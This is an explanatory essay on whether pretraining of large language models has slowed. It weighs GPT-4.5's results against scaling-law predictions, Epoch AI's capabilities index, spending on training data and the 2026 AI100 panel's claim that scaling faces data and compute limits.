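The claim that pretraining had slowed reached the press about a month before Sutskever's speech at NeurIPS. In November 2024 the technology site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some employees thought it was no more reliable than its predecessor at certain tasks, including programming. Bloomberg then reported that Google's and Anthropic's next models were also falling short of the companies' hopes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on social media that "there is no wall".

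The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is a high standard for judging Orion. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GPT-4 took about 67 times as much computing power to train as GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founding members, put its pretraining compute at about ten times that of GPT-4. Even if scaling laws held perfectly, a tenfold increase in compute would bring a smaller gain than a 67-fold increase.

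The constants that Qin and colleagues fitted give a rough idea of how much smaller. Suppose each step increases the network and the text by the same factor, so that a tenfold increase in computing power means about 3.2 times as much of each. The two parts of the loss that training can reduce, one due to the size of the network and the other to the amount of text, then change as follows:

| Step in computing power | Part due to network size | Part due to amount of text |
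|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| After a 67-fold increase | 55 | 40 |
| After a further tenfold increase | 40 | 24 |

The step to GPT-4 removes 45 and 60 points, and the step to Orion removes 15 and 16. Orion would therefore have lowered the loss by only a quarter to a third as much as GPT-4 did, even if nothing had gone wrong. The constants come from tiny models, and OpenAI changed its methods between releases, so the exact ratio is unreliable. But the Chinchilla law predicts a disappointing Orion, and only a much worse result than the one reported would show that the law had failed.

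OpenAI's test results for GPT-4.5 show where the extra pretraining helped. The company compared it with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, and o3-mini, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
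| 2024 AIME mathematics competition | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, by the widest margin on the competition and almost as widely on facts. The improvement on facts fits the rare-facts theory, which predicts such a gain from a larger network and more text. But a much smaller model with reasoning training did far better than GPT-4.5 on mathematics and programming. That made pretraining look like poor value to a developer choosing what to pay for next, even though it was still improving results.

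OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens for GPT-4.5, thirty times the price of GPT-4o, and removed the model from its API in July 2025. The removal doesn't show that GPT-4.5 had reached a limit on what it could learn, because it may simply have been too expensive to keep.

In a discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, said that computing power had mainly limited research up to GPT-4. With GPT-4.5, he said, the company was much more limited by data, at least for some kinds of data. OpenAI has not published the measurements behind his remark.

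GPT-5 followed in August 2025. Epoch AI concluded that it had probably taken less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first main GPT release to use less than the model before it. Epoch's explanation was that reasoning training had recently begun to improve models more per unit of computing power than pretraining did, and that OpenAI had not had time to apply it on a large scale to a model as big as GPT-4.5. Epoch also expected GPT-6 to use more computing power again. OpenAI has not confirmed the figures, but if Epoch is right, the smaller run reflects a choice between two ways of improving a model and doesn't show that a larger pretraining run would have failed.

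When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited its gains to better pretraining and better post-training, and wrote that there were "no walls in sight". Sebastian Borgeaud, who worked on the model's pretraining, was more cautious in an interview the following month. He said that data had once seemed unlimited but was now limited, and he thought this changed how researchers should work without ending progress. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also said in late 2025 that he saw a lot of room left for improvement in pretraining.

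All three work for companies that gain from such optimism, and none of them published a comparison in which only the pretraining changed. DeepSeek's statement deserves more weight because the company was admitting a weakness. In its V3.2 report, DeepSeek said that the model knew less about the world than the best commercial models, attributed this to less training computation, and promised more pretraining to close the gap. It then trained its V4 models on more than twice as much text as V3, which suggests that its developers expected additional text to help.

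### What the capabilities index can show

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single number for each model. The calculation resembles the one schools use to put pupils who sat different exams on the same scale. It assumes that a model with capability C scores, on a benchmark of difficulty D,

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a describes how sharply that benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Epoch estimates all the values together from a large table of scores. Because many models have taken both old benchmarks and newer, harder ones, the scale can continue upwards after the old ones are no longer of any use.

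OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.7 on this index. The company's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. The rise is

24.3 points in 21 months, or about 14 points a year.

Sutskever announced the end of familiar pretraining in the same month that o1 came out. The best score has since risen 24 points from about 143, so the limits he described did not stop progress in general. Reasonable doubts about individual benchmarks could not account for the whole increase.

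But he predicted the end of a method, not of progress, and the index provides little evidence for or against that prediction. Text, reinforcement learning, algorithms and computing power all changed between o1 and Astra, so a gain of 14 points a year could come half from pretraining and half from reinforcement learning, or almost entirely from one of them.

If GPT-5 was stronger than GPT-4.5 after less training computation, that improvement did not require a bigger training run. The text counts that developers disclose have also risen much more slowly than capability, which suggests that the quantity of text was not the main cause of the gains, though most developers at the top of the index keep their counts secret. Neither observation shows how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from better text, or what more good text would have added.

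The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Most have answers that a program can check, and checkable rewards work best on such tasks. The index could therefore rise steadily while answers to open questions, such as requests for personal advice, hardly improved. Its points also do not measure usefulness, so a rise from 160 to 167 could matter more or less to a user than a rise from 143 to 150.

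### Spending on new data

What companies pay for data is indirect evidence of what they think it is worth. Will Depue (2026), in *A Stargate for Data*, an essay from July, estimates that developers already pay outside suppliers about $7 billion a year, not counting their own collection efforts. Depue is a researcher at OpenAI, and his title refers to the company's enormous programme of data-centre construction. He expects annual spending on data to pass $100 billion by 2030. That would require growth of

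(100/7)^(1/4) ≈ 1.94,

or almost a doubling every year for four years. He gives no source for the $7 billion, and the forecast mostly rests on the idea that data is as important as computing power and that budgets will come to reflect this.

Depue accepts that public text is running short. He says reinforcement learning only delayed the shortage, because the hard, checkable problems available online are being used up too. The remaining material is in company files, undocumented procedures and people's heads. He thinks today's methods would already make models as good at accounting, law or many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for those fields. He also credits focused data collection for OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity. These are informed opinions from someone close to the work, but the two companies also differ in methods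 and computing power, so it's unclear how much of each lead came from data.

He argues that the next dataset can be worth more money even if it teaches the model less. Suppose a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time finishes the whole job 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent it finishes 61 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent, 95 per cent. The last small improvements in accuracy are the most valuable commercially, and a developer may sensibly pay a lot for them. Spending can therefore rise even as the returns to each new example diminish steeply.

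The market for training data is growing. Yao (2026) reports in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that the American data company Snorkel AI was valued at more than $3.5 billion, triple its valuation a year earlier, while its revenue grew eighteenfold. Snorkel used to sell tools for labelling data and now sells finished datasets. In one medical project, specialists wrote eight rules for classifying patient records, a program applied them, and 3,200 records labelled by experts were used to check and refine the rules. The final model classified 93 per cent of cases correctly. An expert's rule can label thousands of records, so counting experts' hours would understate the amount of data they produce.

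Yao's other example, Mecka AI, raised $60 million to record people's everyday movements for training humanoid robots. This shows investors' interest in training data in general but is not evidence about language models.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, is more sceptical of this spending. It argues that paid labelling and user feedback bring "incremental improvements at significant cost and limited scale", far smaller than the gains that followed earlier new sources of data. Depue and the IFP may largely agree on the facts. Both see progress as slow and costly where good data is missing, and both want access to much more of it, but they differ on whether paying for data piece by piece can be enough.

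Readers of Depue's essay objected that companies with valuable private data have good reason to keep it, since selling it would help a developer copy what gives them an edge. One reader suggested models that learn while working inside a customer's systems, without sending anything back to the developer. Another pointed out that a fruit fly learns to avoid a smell after a single shock, so current models' need for so much data may be a flaw in their design. Depue accepts that models may come to learn more efficiently, but he considers such advances too unpredictable to plan around, and notes that more efficient learning can't recover information that nobody has recorded.

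### The AI100 panel on scaling

The best-known recent statement that scaling is reaching its limits is in *AI Goes Mainstream*, which appeared on 10 November 2026. It is the third report from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which appoints a panel to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of 12, whose members include Peter Norvig, Toby Walsh and Sara Hooker.

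Scaling powered the main advances in generative AI over the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints", according to the report's takeaways as listed in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026). The panel sees the frontier shifting towards reasoning and towards more computation when a model answers. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) describes the two constraints as a shortage of new, high-quality data and the excessive cost of computing power for the largest models. The panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to play a larger part in the next phase.

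The panel's economic findings mainly concern cost rather than the scarcity of text. It judged that AI "is not yet paying its way", with no visible effect so far in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. If investors lose patience, developers may stop building larger models while plenty of useful text remains. A shortage of text would limit even a developer with unlimited money, unless that money could buy new data of the kind Depue has in mind.

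Constantin's headline makes a stronger claim than the takeaways do. The panel also wrote that if the present pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five, which suggests it did not expect progress to stall. It forecast a change in how developers make progress, which is close to what Sutskever said in 2024. Much of that change had already happened by the time the report came out. By early 2025, reasoning training had overtaken pretraining as the main subject of interest, as the reception of GPT-4.5 showed.

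Another Stanford project, which began within AI100, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion earlier in 2026. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks benchmarks, investment and adoption every year. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* quotes the report as finding that "AI capability is not plateauing". It also lists figures from the report showing that scores on a set of software problems rose from about 60 per cent to nearly 100 in a year, and scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, from 8.8 to more than 38.

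Both reports can be right, because the index measures how well models perform, while the panel was describing how developers improve them. A benchmark score does not show whether the next gain will require ten times as much text, ten times as much money or a better algorithm. The panel's claim about data needs other evidence, such as a large training run that fell short of its scaling law because good text ran out, but no developer has published one.
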